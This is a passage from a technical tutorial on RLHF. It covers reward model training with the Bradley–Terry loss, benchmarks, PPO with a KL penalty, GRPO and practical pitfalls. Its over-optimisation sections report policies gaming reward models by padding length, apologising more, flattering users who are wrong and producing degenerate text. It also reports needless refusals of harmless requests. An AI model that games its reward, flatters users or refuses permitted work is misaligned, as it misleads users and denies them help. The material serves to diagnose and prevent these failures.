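Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that a labeller will choose A 69% of the time. If the labeller does choose A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeller chooses B, which had a predicted probability of 0.31, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17.

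Training then raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's. The push on each is 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. If the labeller chose A, the gap is 0.8 and the push is 0.31. If the labeller chose B, the gap is −0.8 and the push is 0.69, more than twice as strong. Training moves the scores by changing the network's parameters, so the scores of similar responses to other prompts move too, which lets the reward model apply what it learns to new responses.

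Under this weighting, a pair with equal scores gets a push of 0.5, while a pair where the model strongly favours the rejected response gets a push close to 1. Some of these misranked pairs are real errors by the model, but others are careless labels, which can therefore have more influence than their number suggests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the weighting as concentrating on hard examples, with the largest updates for pairs that have similar scores, which is true only of pairs the model already ranks correctly.

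If many labellers judged the same pair and 69% of them chose A, the pushes in the two directions would cancel at a gap of 0.8. The gap settles at ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the share of labellers who choose the better response. It therefore measures how widely people agree on a choice, which is not quite the same as how much better the response is. If two essays were identical except for a spelling mistake in the first line of one, nearly everyone would prefer the one without the mistake, so the gap would be large even though the difference is trivial.

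### Why only differences count

Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the gaps between scores, so the predictions stay the same. The amount added can even vary between prompts, because each comparison involves two responses to the same prompt. If one response scores 3 and a response to a different prompt scores 1, the comparisons provide no direct evidence that the first is better. Doubling the scores does change the predictions. In the example, the gap becomes 1.6 and the prediction becomes 83%. The data therefore determine the scale of the scores but not the zero point.

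Reinforcement learning uses the score rather than the difference between two scores, so an arbitrary offset would carry over into the reward. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a constant that gave the responses labellers wrote an average score of 0. With this constant, a score above zero roughly means that a response is better than a typical one written by a labeller, though only on average across prompts.

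### What the formula leaves out

The Bradley–Terry model is a simplification in several ways. It cannot represent ties, so Ouyang and colleagues dropped them from the training data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that it also assumes consistent orderings. If people prefer A to B and B to C, the model implies that they prefer A to C by a wider margin. But people might choose A over B because it is more accurate, B over C because it is clearer, and C over A because it is shorter, and no set of scores can reproduce all three choices. A single score also can't show whether a response lost points for being unsafe or unhelpful.

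The scores are still useful for the kinds of responses people compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* presents the formula as a local approximation that describes those responses. The approximation becomes less reliable when the policy starts to write other kinds.

Some teams add a margin m to the loss, making it −log σ(r_w − r_l − m). In the example, a margin of 0.5 raises the loss from 0.37 to 0.55 even though the ranking is right, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. If labellers recorded how strongly they preferred a response, the margin can be larger for strong preferences. With a margin, however, a score gap no longer translates directly into a predicted probability.

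### One batch per prompt and one pass over the data

Overfitting means that a model memorises its training examples instead of learning something that applies to new ones. Reward models are prone to it because most comparisons have only one label. No conflicting label limits the gap between the two responses' scores, so a model that has memorised a pair can keep reducing its loss by widening that gap.

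InstructGPT's rankings made overfitting worse. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all pairs into one dataset, the model could train on the same response up to eight separate times in a single pass, and it overfitted before the pass was over. They solved the problem by putting all pairs from one prompt into the same batch, so that each response affected only one update. Accuracy on unseen comparisons improved a lot. Training also took less computation, since the model processed each of the nine responses only once to get the scores for all 36 pairs. They averaged the loss for each prompt over its pairs so that a ranking of nine wouldn't count six times as much as a ranking of four.

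Even with this arrangement, a second epoch (pass over the data) quickly led to overfitting. Changes of up to 50% in the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, made little difference.

One epoch has been the usual practice ever since, but it is not a firm rule. Malik and colleagues tried one, two and three epochs, and eight of their eighteen best reward models were trained for two. Several that trained for more than one epoch also worked well in reinforcement learning. A cautious team can start with one epoch, save the model at intervals, and try a second only if the loss on comparisons held out of training is still falling.

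### How large the reward model should be

OpenAI trained InstructGPT policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for all of them. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss on held-out data, but its training was less stable. This was a particular problem because OpenAI also used the reward model as the starting point for PPO's value function, a second network that estimates how much reward to expect. Two more networks of that size would also have made PPO need far more compute. In preliminary experiments, the smaller reward model led to equally good policies.

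Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, December 2025) did the opposite, using a 72-billion-parameter reward model to train policies with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Its reinforcement learning algorithm has no value function, so OpenAI's main objection did not apply. Nvidia also compared reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Larger models scored higher on RewardBench (described below), from 92.0 for the smallest to 95.2 for the largest.

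The differences were more obvious in reinforcement learning. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer responses, whereas with the largest one, response length stayed much more stable. The researchers conclude that small reward models give more weight to style and large ones to overall quality. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) finds smaller benefits from size. Reward models that output a single score improved only marginally up to 70 billion parameters, while those that write out a judgement gained more. But those results come from benchmarks, which may miss the behaviour that Nvidia saw during policy training.

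### The Nemotron-Cascade recipe

The Nemotron-Cascade reward model started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an instruction-following model from Alibaba, and was trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on 82,000 comparisons. About 10,000 came from HelpSteer2, an earlier human-labelled dataset from Nvidia. Another 36,000 came from HelpSteer3, after the researchers removed the ties.

The remaining 36,000 or so were in-house data, including pairs in which a stronger model had written the worse response. To make these pairs, the researchers had a language model rewrite a prompt so that it was slightly off topic. The stronger model answered the rewritten prompt, and a weaker model answered the original. The stronger model's response is therefore well written but answers the wrong question, so a reward model cannot get the pair right just by recognising the better writer. Asking a strong model to include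 subtle errors on purpose did not work.

The settings are similar to those of other recipes, except that larger reward models tend to use lower learning rates:

| | InstructGPT | Nemotron-Cascade | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6 billion | 72 billion | 0.6 and 4 billion |
| Batch size | 64 prompts (up to 2,304 comparisons) | 256 comparisons | 32 comparisons |
| Learning rate | 9e-6 | 2e-6 | 2e-5 and 1e-5 |
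| Epochs | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Wang, Lee and colleagues also tried longer training but got the best results from one epoch. With 82,000 comparisons in batches of 256, one epoch is only about 320 updates.

A newer or more capable starting model does not necessarily make a better reward model. WorldPM, a version of Qwen2.5-72B already trained on about 15 million preference examples, gave better results early in training, but the ordinary Qwen2.5-72B caught up and finished slightly ahead, at 95.2 against 94.1 on RewardBench. Qwen3-14B, a newer model that can reason at length before answering, scored only 46.4 with reasoning turned on, which is worse than guessing. With reasoning turned off it scored 91.7, still below the 93.2 of the older Qwen2.5 model of the same size. The researchers suspect that Qwen3's training had focused on mathematics and code at the expense of general preferences.

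### Accuracy and its ceiling

The simplest check is accuracy on held-out comparisons, the share in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response the labeller chose. Training and test data have to be split at least by prompt, because pairs from the same ranking share responses. OpenAI split its data by customer, so that a customer's habitual phrasing could not appear in both sets.

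Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a reward model had learned only the tastes of particular people. They divided their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Accuracy was 72.4% for labellers in the training groups and 69.6% for those in the group left out. The drop is small, but all the labellers had passed the same screening test, so the result is much better evidence about replacing some labellers with similar ones than about the general public.

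No reward model can reach perfect accuracy on noisy labels, so an accuracy of 72% may be better than it sounds. The best possible reward model always predicts the majority choice, which matches a randomly chosen labeller at least as often as two random labellers match each other. The maximum achievable accuracy is therefore at least as high as the agreement rate between labellers, although people sometimes treat the two as equal.

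For InstructGPT, the ceiling on reward model accuracy is somewhere between 73%, the rate at which labellers agreed with each other, and 84%, the accuracy that rate implies if all comparisons are equally difficult. The reward model's 72.4% could therefore be almost at the ceiling or more than ten points below it. To narrow this down, a team can collect five or more labels for each of a few hundred test comparisons and measure accuracy separately on the pairs where nearly all labellers agree. A good reward model should get most of those pairs right, and any errors there are worth reading individually.

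Test sets also need to be large enough. With 400 comparisons and an accuracy of 72%, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, so a test of that size could easily miss the difference between OpenAI's two groups. With 2,000 comparisons, the margin is about 2 points.

Unlike accuracy, held-out loss depends on how confident the model's predictions are. A model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. If every comparison were equally difficult and labellers were right 84% of the time, the lowest achievable loss would be about 0.44. When accuracy holds steady but held-out loss rises, the model is becoming overconfident. A team can confirm this by grouping comparisons by predicted probability. Where the model gives one response about a 90% chance of being preferred, labellers should have chosen that response about 90% of the time.

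### Tests for length bias

Since longer responses are sometimes better, the question is whether the reward model relies on length when it shouldn't.

Overall accuracy can hide a bias towards length. If labellers chose the longer response in 60% of test comparisons, a reward model that always scores the longer response higher will be 60% accurate and appear to have learned something. The team should therefore measure accuracy separately for comparisons where the longer response won and those where the shorter one won, because this model would get every comparison in the second group wrong.

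Another useful check is to compare the reward model's average predicted probability that the longer response is preferred with how often it actually was. Simply counting how often the longer response gets the higher score can be misleading. If the longer response had a 60% chance of being preferred in every pair, a perfect reward model would score it higher every time, but the model's average prediction would still be 60%.

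The padding test for labellers works even better for a reward model, because scoring a response takes very little compute. A team can add repetition to thousands of responses and see how many scores go up. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists a public test, Long-form RewardBench, that measures how sensitive reward models are to a response's length and to the position of an error within it.

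The bias may become obvious only once a policy trains against the reward model. Nvidia measured its policies on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to difficult user requests. The benchmark has an optional correction for length and formatting, called style control. In one run with the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy scored 50.8 without the correction and 45.8 with it, so part of the apparent improvement came from length and formatting. Possible remedies include penalizing length during training and adding comparisons in which the shorter response is clearly better.

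### Public benchmarks

A benchmark lets a team compare its reward model with others on the same data. *RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used one. Its items cover chat, reasoning and safety. Each has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and the reward model has to score the better response higher. Scores soon became too high to distinguish good reward models from one another. For example, all of Nvidia's Qwen2.5 versions scored above 90.

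RewardBench 2, published in 2025, is harder than the original, and leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. It usually pairs one correct response with three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. The six categories are factuality, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u), mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. The ties category uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer without strongly preferring one correct colour to another.

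Some of the results that Malik and colleagues report are:

| Model | Type | Average | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Language model as judge | 82.1 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language model as judge | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Language model as judge | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 |
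| Malik and colleagues' best 70B model | Reward model | 76.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 88.4 |

The general-purpose models in this table are from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. *R-Align* (2026) reports 87.9 for Qwen3-14B as a judge, but that score may not be comparable with the 84.1 at the top of the table. The paper describes its tests as pairwise, so random guesses would be right half the time.

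An 8-billion-parameter model ranks first, so data and training matter as well as size. In experiments by Malik and colleagues, one collection of 80,000 comparisons helped most with safety and staying on topic, another with 270,000 was better for factuality, and combining them beat either one alone for every starting model they tested. Scores also differ widely between categories, which the average doesn't show. The best reward model is right on 97% of safety items but only 66% of items with precise instructions, and a team building a legal drafting tool might care more about the second figure.

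### Best-of-N as a cheap trial

A public benchmark tests the reward model on other people's prompts and other models' responses, while best-of-N sampling tests it on responses from the policy it will train. The team samples N responses to each prompt from the SFT model and checks whether the ones the reward model scores highest are better than ordinary ones. This doesn't change any parameters, so it needs neither a PPO run nor PPO software.

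With 300 prompts and N set to 16, the team generates 4,800 responses. For each prompt, labellers compare the top-scoring response with a randomly chosen one from the same 16, so the trial needs only 300 new human comparisons. If labellers prefer the top-scoring response in 60% of them, that is clearly better than chance, since the margin of error is about 6 points. If they prefer it only half the time, the reward model can't identify improvements even among the SFT model's responses, and there is little reason to start reinforcement learning. The team can also repeat the trial with larger values of N. If the scores keep rising but labellers stop preferring the selected responses, high scores have begun to reflect something other than quality.

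Malik and colleagues ran a version of this trial with automatic tests instead of labellers. They sampled 16 responses per prompt from Tülu 3 8B SFT for seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following, and used 113 reward models to choose among them. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect linear relation. Benchmark accuracy is therefore a good guide to how well a reward model chooses from a fixed set of responses.

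### Whether accuracy predicts a better policy

Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the policy changes in response to the scores, and the results are much less encouraging. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive correlation, in a synthetic setting, between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which used real RLHF runs, found a negative correlation for the top models on the original RewardBench, possibly because developers had begun to tune their reward models to that benchmark. Malik and colleagues also saw signs of such tuning, as scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench matched less well for other people's reward models than for their own.

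They also ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting each time from Tülu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The weakest reward models produced weaker policies. But reward models with accuracies from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all produced policies that scored about the same. Those scores were close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO, a method that uses the comparisons directly.

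Some reward models with top scores failed to improve the policy much. These had started from a different model than the policy, or had trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct worked poorly for training a policy that started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, even though both starting models descend from the same base model. Best-of-N would not have revealed the problem, since benchmark scores still matched best-of-N results for these reward models. Malik and colleagues therefore advise teams to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

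Nvidia's results suggest that this advice has exceptions. The Nemotron-Cascade reward model came from Qwen2.5 and the policies from Qwen3, but reinforcement learning still raised the 8-billion-parameter reasoning policy's Arena-Hard score from 71.7 to 89.9. The reward model was nine times as large as that policy, and the researchers used only prompts from the reward model's training data. Either could explain why the mismatch did less harm, but nobody seems to have tested them separately. The two teams agree on the value of benchmarks. Wang, Lee and colleagues found that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually led to poor policies, but the highest-scoring one did not necessarily lead to the best policy.

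*R-Align* trained the same Qwen3-8B policy under the same conditions with each of two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Both reward models write out a judgement, and they had comparable scores on three benchmarks. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. The reward rose steadily in both runs, so a team that watched only the reward would have missed the decline.

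Accuracy can miss so much partly because it ignores the size of the gaps between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that more accurate reward models do not necessarily produce stronger policies. Malik and colleagues cite it for the finding that the spread of scores across a policy's responses also matters. If 16 responses have scores between 1.00 and 1.02, their order may be perfect, but the differences are too small to change the policy much. Some algorithms rescale the scores within each group of responses, which restores the spread but also magnifies any noise.

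Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. Misranking two mediocre responses probably does little harm, whereas scoring a fluent fabrication above a correct answer rewards the policy for fabricating. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes versions of accuracy that weight each error by the harm it does to training. These usually predicted the policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

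Benchmarks are therefore useful for rejecting bad reward models but not for choosing between good ones. To choose, a team needs to do a short reinforcement learning run with each candidate and have people compare the resulting policies.

### Common failures and their symptoms

Some failures are visible before reinforcement learning starts, while others appear only in the policy:

| Failure | Symptom |
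|---|---|
| Overfitting | Training loss keeps falling while held-out loss rises |
| Test comparisons that share responses with the training data | Accuracy above the ceiling that label noise allows |
| Chosen and rejected responses swapped in the code | Accuracy well below 50% |
| Score read from a filler token | The same response gets different scores in different batches |
| Labellers with unusual tastes | Accuracy drops on labellers left out of training |
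| Length bias | Low accuracy where the shorter response won; the policy's responses keep getting longer |
| Scores too close together | Good accuracy, but the policy barely changes |
| Mismatch between reward model and policy | Good benchmark and best-of-N results, but little improvement from reinforcement learning |
| Unfamiliar prompts | Policy training becomes unstable or collapses |
| Little weight on exact constraints | The policy writes better responses overall but ignores word limits and similar rules |

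When Nvidia's researchers added prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data, the scores became unreliable and policy training sometimes collapsed, so they went back to prompts from that data. They also removed mathematics prompts, because leaving them in had lowered the policy's result on a mathematics competition by 2%. A program can check answers to mathematics prompts more reliably than a reward model can.

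The problem with exact constraints remained. On IFEval, which checks whether responses obey rules such as a required word count, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning policy's score fell from 66.3 to 45.5 after RLHF, although it improved on nearly every other test. Wang, Lee and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to RLHF prompts that resembled those in IFEval, and partly to a reward model that favoured qualities people like over strict compliance. They corrected this with a separate round of reinforcement learning in which a program checked whether responses obeyed the rules.

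## Training the language model against the reward model

Once the reward model works, a team can use it to train the policy. One step of the loop goes as follows:

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts.
2. The policy writes a response to each prompt.
3. The reward model scores each finished response.
4. The program subtracts the KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the model it started from.
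5. A value model estimates how much reward to expect, and the program compares this estimate with the reward each response received.
6. PPO adjusts the policy so that it becomes more likely to write responses that beat the estimate and less likely to write the others.

Ouyang and colleagues used batches of 512 and stopped after 256,000 responses, or 500 steps. They had about 31,000 prompts, so each was used about eight times. The policy generated a new response each time, whereas in SFT the target text never changes.

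### The KL penalty

The reward for a response y to a prompt x is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy would write this response, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would. The starting model, usually the SFT model, stays frozen. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over many of the policy's responses, equals the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. Training therefore maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence.

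Suppose a user asks whether 91 is a prime number and the policy answers "No." This response has three tokens: the word, the full stop and a token that marks the end.

| Token | Probability under the policy | Probability under the starting model | Ratio | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| . | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| End | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

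The policy is 1.5 × 2 × 1 = 3 times as likely as the starting model to write this response, and ln 3 is 1.10. If the reward model's score is 1.50 and β is 0.02, as it was for InstructGPT, the penalty is 0.02 × 1.10 = 0.022 and the reward is about 1.48.

The penalty is tiny because the response is short. In a response of 300 tokens, each 1.2 times as likely under the policy as under the starting model, the logarithms add up to about 55 and the penalty is 1.1, which would cancel most of the same score. A single response can have a negative penalty if the policy is less likely to write it than the starting model was, but the average over many responses can't fall below zero.

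### Expected reward and clipping

A reward of 1.48 is good only if the policy usually gets less. At each token, the value model predicts the reward still to come, and the advantage measures how much better the outcome was than that prediction. Suppose the value model predicts 1.00 before the response starts and 1.45 after the policy writes "No". Most of the credit then goes to that word and very little to the full stop. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

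Clipping limits how far PPO changes a token's probability. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote it, and its advantage is positive. With the usual clipping value of 0.2, PPO stops raising the probability once it has risen by 20%, to 0.12. If the advantage is negative, PPO stops lowering it at 0.08. The limit is needed because PPO's estimates come from responses that an earlier version of the policy wrote, and they become less reliable as the policy changes. Lambert points out that clipping works in only one direction. If other updates have lowered the probability of a token with a positive advantage to 0.07, PPO still raises it.

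Clipping discourages large changes from the version of the policy that generated the current batch, but small changes can still add up over hundreds of batches. The KL penalty discourages this cumulative drift by penalizing the policy's divergence from the model as it was before the first batch.

Clipping also has no effect on the first update from a batch, because the policy hasn't changed yet. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), a replication of OpenAI's summarisation work, used four passes over each batch, so clipping could affect the later updates. According to Lambert, language model teams often make just one update per batch, which leaves only the KL penalty to limit how far the policy moves.

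### Four models in memory

SFT needs one model in memory, while standard PPO needs four:

- the policy, which training changes
- the value model, which training also changes
- the reward model, which stays frozen
- the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model for the KL penalty.

With common settings, a model in training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the program also stores gradients, a more precise copy of the parameters and two running averages for the optimiser. A frozen model takes about 2 bytes per parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, SFT needs around 112 GB, and PPO with four models of that size needs around 252 GB. Neither figure includes the memory for processing the text. Even with eight H100 GPUs, Huang and colleagues moved the reward and reference models out of GPU memory when training their 6.9-billion-parameter policy.

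In addition to the memory demands, an RLHF program has to generate new text at every step, whereas an SFT program reads fixed text. Software that is good at training is usually slow at generating, so many teams run a separate generation program on its own GPUs and periodically send it the updated parameters. If the two programs take turns, one very long response can leave most of the GPUs idle. Running them at the same time is faster, but the policy then learns from responses written by a slightly older version of itself, and training can become unstable if that version is too old.

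Errors are also harder to find than in SFT, where a falling loss on held-out text is decent evidence that the program works. In RLHF, the reward can rise because the responses are getting better, because the reward model gives some bad responses high scores, or because the program is reading the score from the wrong token.

### Methods without a value model

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek developed and used for its V3 and R1 models, drops the value model. The policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and their average score replaces the predicted reward. If four responses score 1, 2, 2 and 3, the average is 2. GRPO subtracts this average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, 0.71, so the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4.

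GRPO saves memory and avoids training a value model, which is hard to do well. But every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a good opening gets no more credit than a weak paragraph after it. Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify noise, since scores of 1.99, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.01 produce the same advantages as scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division.

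REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) is simpler and does no clipping. It subtracts the average reward of the other responses from each response's reward, so the best response in the example gets 3 − 1.67 = 1.33. Two newer methods, GSPO and CISPO, keep a limit but change how it works, because the probability ratios of single tokens can vary erratically in very large models. GSPO calculates one ratio for the whole response. CISPO caps a token's weight instead of dropping the token from the update, so a rare but important token still affects training.

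These methods all still need a reward, and most recipes keep the KL penalty and its reference model. GRPO with the usual separate reward model therefore uses three models instead of four.

Developers use different algorithms for this step. Lambert reports that Cohere used contrastive policy gradient for Command A, and that Apple and the developers of Kimi k1.5 used variants of mirror descent, another way to limit each update. The choice probably matters less for RLHF than the number of algorithms suggests. Lambert argues that much of the difference between PPO and simpler methods is in how they limit the size of updates, and that these limits matter less when the policy starts from a capable language model and already has a KL penalty.

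### Over-optimisation

As the policy learns to score higher, its responses become less like those in the reward model's training data, where the scores are most accurate. They shift fastest towards whatever the reward model overrates. Over-optimisation means continuing to raise the score after the responses have stopped improving.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a model with three possible responses to a prompt. Their probabilities are 49%, 49% and 2%, and their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is weighted 60% on quality and 40% on an irrelevant feature, and the third response has so much of this feature that it scores highest.

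To see what β does here, suppose only the third response has the feature at all. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. If training runs until it can improve the objective no further, each response ends up with a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β). The results for two values of β are:

| | First response | Second response | Third response | Average reward | Average quality |
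|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

With the stronger penalty, training mostly shifts probability from the second response to the first, and quality improves. With the weaker penalty, the worst response becomes the most likely one while the reward keeps rising. The reward model overrates that response, but the response was so rare before training that a test on a few hundred ordinary responses could easily have missed the error.

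The same pattern appears in real training runs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) based the reward on a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions, the rubric score and an independent quality score first rose together. The independent score peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600 it had fallen, while the rubric score had climbed to 72%. On science questions, the independent score fell 22 points from its peak.

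Not every error in a reward model causes this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a reward model that adds the same constant to every score. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is correct, so choosing the highest scores does no harm. The paper also cites research on selection methods such as best-of-N in which quality fell from the beginning, or fell and then recovered, depending on the conditions, so a team can't count on a safe early period.

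*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* distinguishes two kinds of harmful reward model error. If the reward model scores a bad response above the best one, the policy can end up producing the bad one. If it scores the bad response below the best one but above the policy's current average, the policy can get stuck near the bad response for a long time. The reward then levels off early, and a team might wrongly conclude that training has finished.

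### Symptoms and remedies

The clearest symptom of over-optimisation is a reward that keeps rising while people stop preferring the new responses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking for it with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests. If preference has fallen, the quickest remedy is to return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy). A higher β may prevent the problem in the next run. A more thorough remedy is to have labellers compare the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model on those comparisons. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites an analysis in which repeated retraining slowed over-optimisation, but each round helped less than the one before.

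Answers often get longer as the reward rises, and some of the added length may be useful. Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length and found that their PPO models still beat the SFT models at every length. The improvement therefore wasn't just padding, although longer summaries also won more often. If a model's advantage disappears at equal length, the team needs a length penalty or more comparisons in which the shorter response wins.

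*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The language model apologised more and more until training collapsed. Counting the most common opening phrases in its responses at each checkpoint would probably catch this early. The remedy is to add comparisons in which the apologetic response loses, then retrain the reward model.

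**Flattery.** If labellers preferred responses that agreed with them, the reward model will score agreement higher, and the policy will learn to agree with users who are wrong. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 partly for this reason. The test for labellers, in which the user states opposite opinions in two versions of a prompt, also works on the reward model and the policy. A higher β slows the policy's shift towards agreement, but correcting the reward model requires comparisons in which labellers preferred a polite correction to agreement.

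**Needless refusals** can arise when the safety data contains many harmful requests, for which refusing is the better response, and few harmless ones that sound similar. The reward model may then favour a refusal when someone asks how to kill a process on a Linux computer. The team can track the refusal rate on a fixed set of harmless questions like this and add comparisons in which a helpful answer is preferred to a refusal. Removing safety data would also reduce needless refusals, but it would make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

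In two of the runs by Huang and colleagues with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the summaries turned into strings of words without spaces, such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". GPT-3.5, used as the judge, rated them above human-written summaries less than 20% of the time. The KL divergence had reached about 50 in one run and 85 in the other. With β set to 0.05, the KL penalty subtracted 2.5 and 4.25 points from the reward, which wasn't enough to stop the policy, and both runs still ended with higher total rewards. A sharp rise in KL divergence is a good reason to read some responses before continuing.

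### Choosing β and when to stop

Ouyang and colleagues trained policies with different values of β and had people rate the results. Values of 0 and 2 both worked poorly, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. Huang and colleagues used 0.05. These values don't transfer directly to another project, because the scale of the scores differs between reward models. If one reward model's scores are twice as spread out as another's, β has to be twice as large to have the same effect.

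Some older systems adjusted β automatically to keep the KL divergence near a target. Most recent ones keep β fixed, according to Lambert, so the team has to find a good value by trial. Each trial takes a training run and some human judgements.

The learning rate needs tuning too. Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of rates for the 1.3- and 6-billion-parameter policies, and every run with a rate above 8.05e-6 diverged when training didn't include pretraining text. For the 175-billion-parameter policy, they had enough compute to test only two rates.

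More training isn't always better. For the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, training on more than 256,000 responses did not help. When Ouyang and colleagues doubled that number, scores on two reading tests, SQuADv2 and DROP, started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them. It is sensible to save the policy at intervals and have people compare several checkpoints with the SFT model on held-out prompts. Five checkpoints with 300 comparisons each would need 1,500 judgements. An automatic judge can narrow the candidates first, but it may share some of the reward model's biases, such as a preference for length. Ouyang and colleagues used human ratings to choose their final models.

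### Mixing in pretraining text

RLHF can make a model worse at tasks that the prompts don't cover. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues added a second term to the objective, which rewards the policy for predicting ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data. At each update, the program combined the PPO gradient with a gradient from this text. The results for the 175-billion-parameter models, with worked examples in the prompt, were:

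| Test | GPT-3 | PPO alone | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The mix reversed the whole drop in score on SQuADv2 and most of the drop on the other two benchmarks, with little effect on labellers' preferences. A stronger KL penalty did not restore the reading scores in tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even with β set to 2, 100 times its normal value. That setting also cut the reward sharply.

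InstructGPT used eight pretraining examples for each response, which doubled the training time. With four, the policy often got worse at predicting pretraining text during the run. Early results looked better with 32, but training took several times as long.

Mixing in pretraining text also made the models less truthful on TruthfulQA. With the standard question format, the 1.3-billion-parameter model answered truthfully 55% of the time after PPO alone and 30% with the mix. At 175 billion parameters, the rate fell less, from 76% to 71%. Internet text contains many common misconceptions, and the mix may help the model retain them. Truthfulness is therefore worth checking when using the mix, especially with a small model.

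### Implementation details that decide success

Huang and colleagues largely reproduced OpenAI's 2020 results on summaries using open models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Larger models produced better summaries, and GPT-3.5 rated those of the best 6.9-billion-parameter model above human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. To reproduce the results, they had to work out 25 details, including several that the original paper did not explain and some that look trivial but can ruin a run.

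Many programs use the same token to mark the end of a response and to pad short texts. Training ignores padding, so it also ignores the end marker, and the model may never learn to stop. Huang and colleagues used a separate token for each.

The reward model learned to give meaningful scores only at the end marker, so during PPO, a response that reaches the length limit without one gets an arbitrary score. The researchers gave such responses a fixed reward of −1 instead. A team that copies this should check that −1 is lower than a typical score from its own reward model. Otherwise, the policy could learn to keep writing until it reaches the limit.

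Dropout, a common training technique, switches off random parts of the network, so the same model calculates different probabilities for the same text. PPO would treat those differences as changes in the policy, and the KL penalty would also be wrong, so Huang and colleagues turned dropout off.

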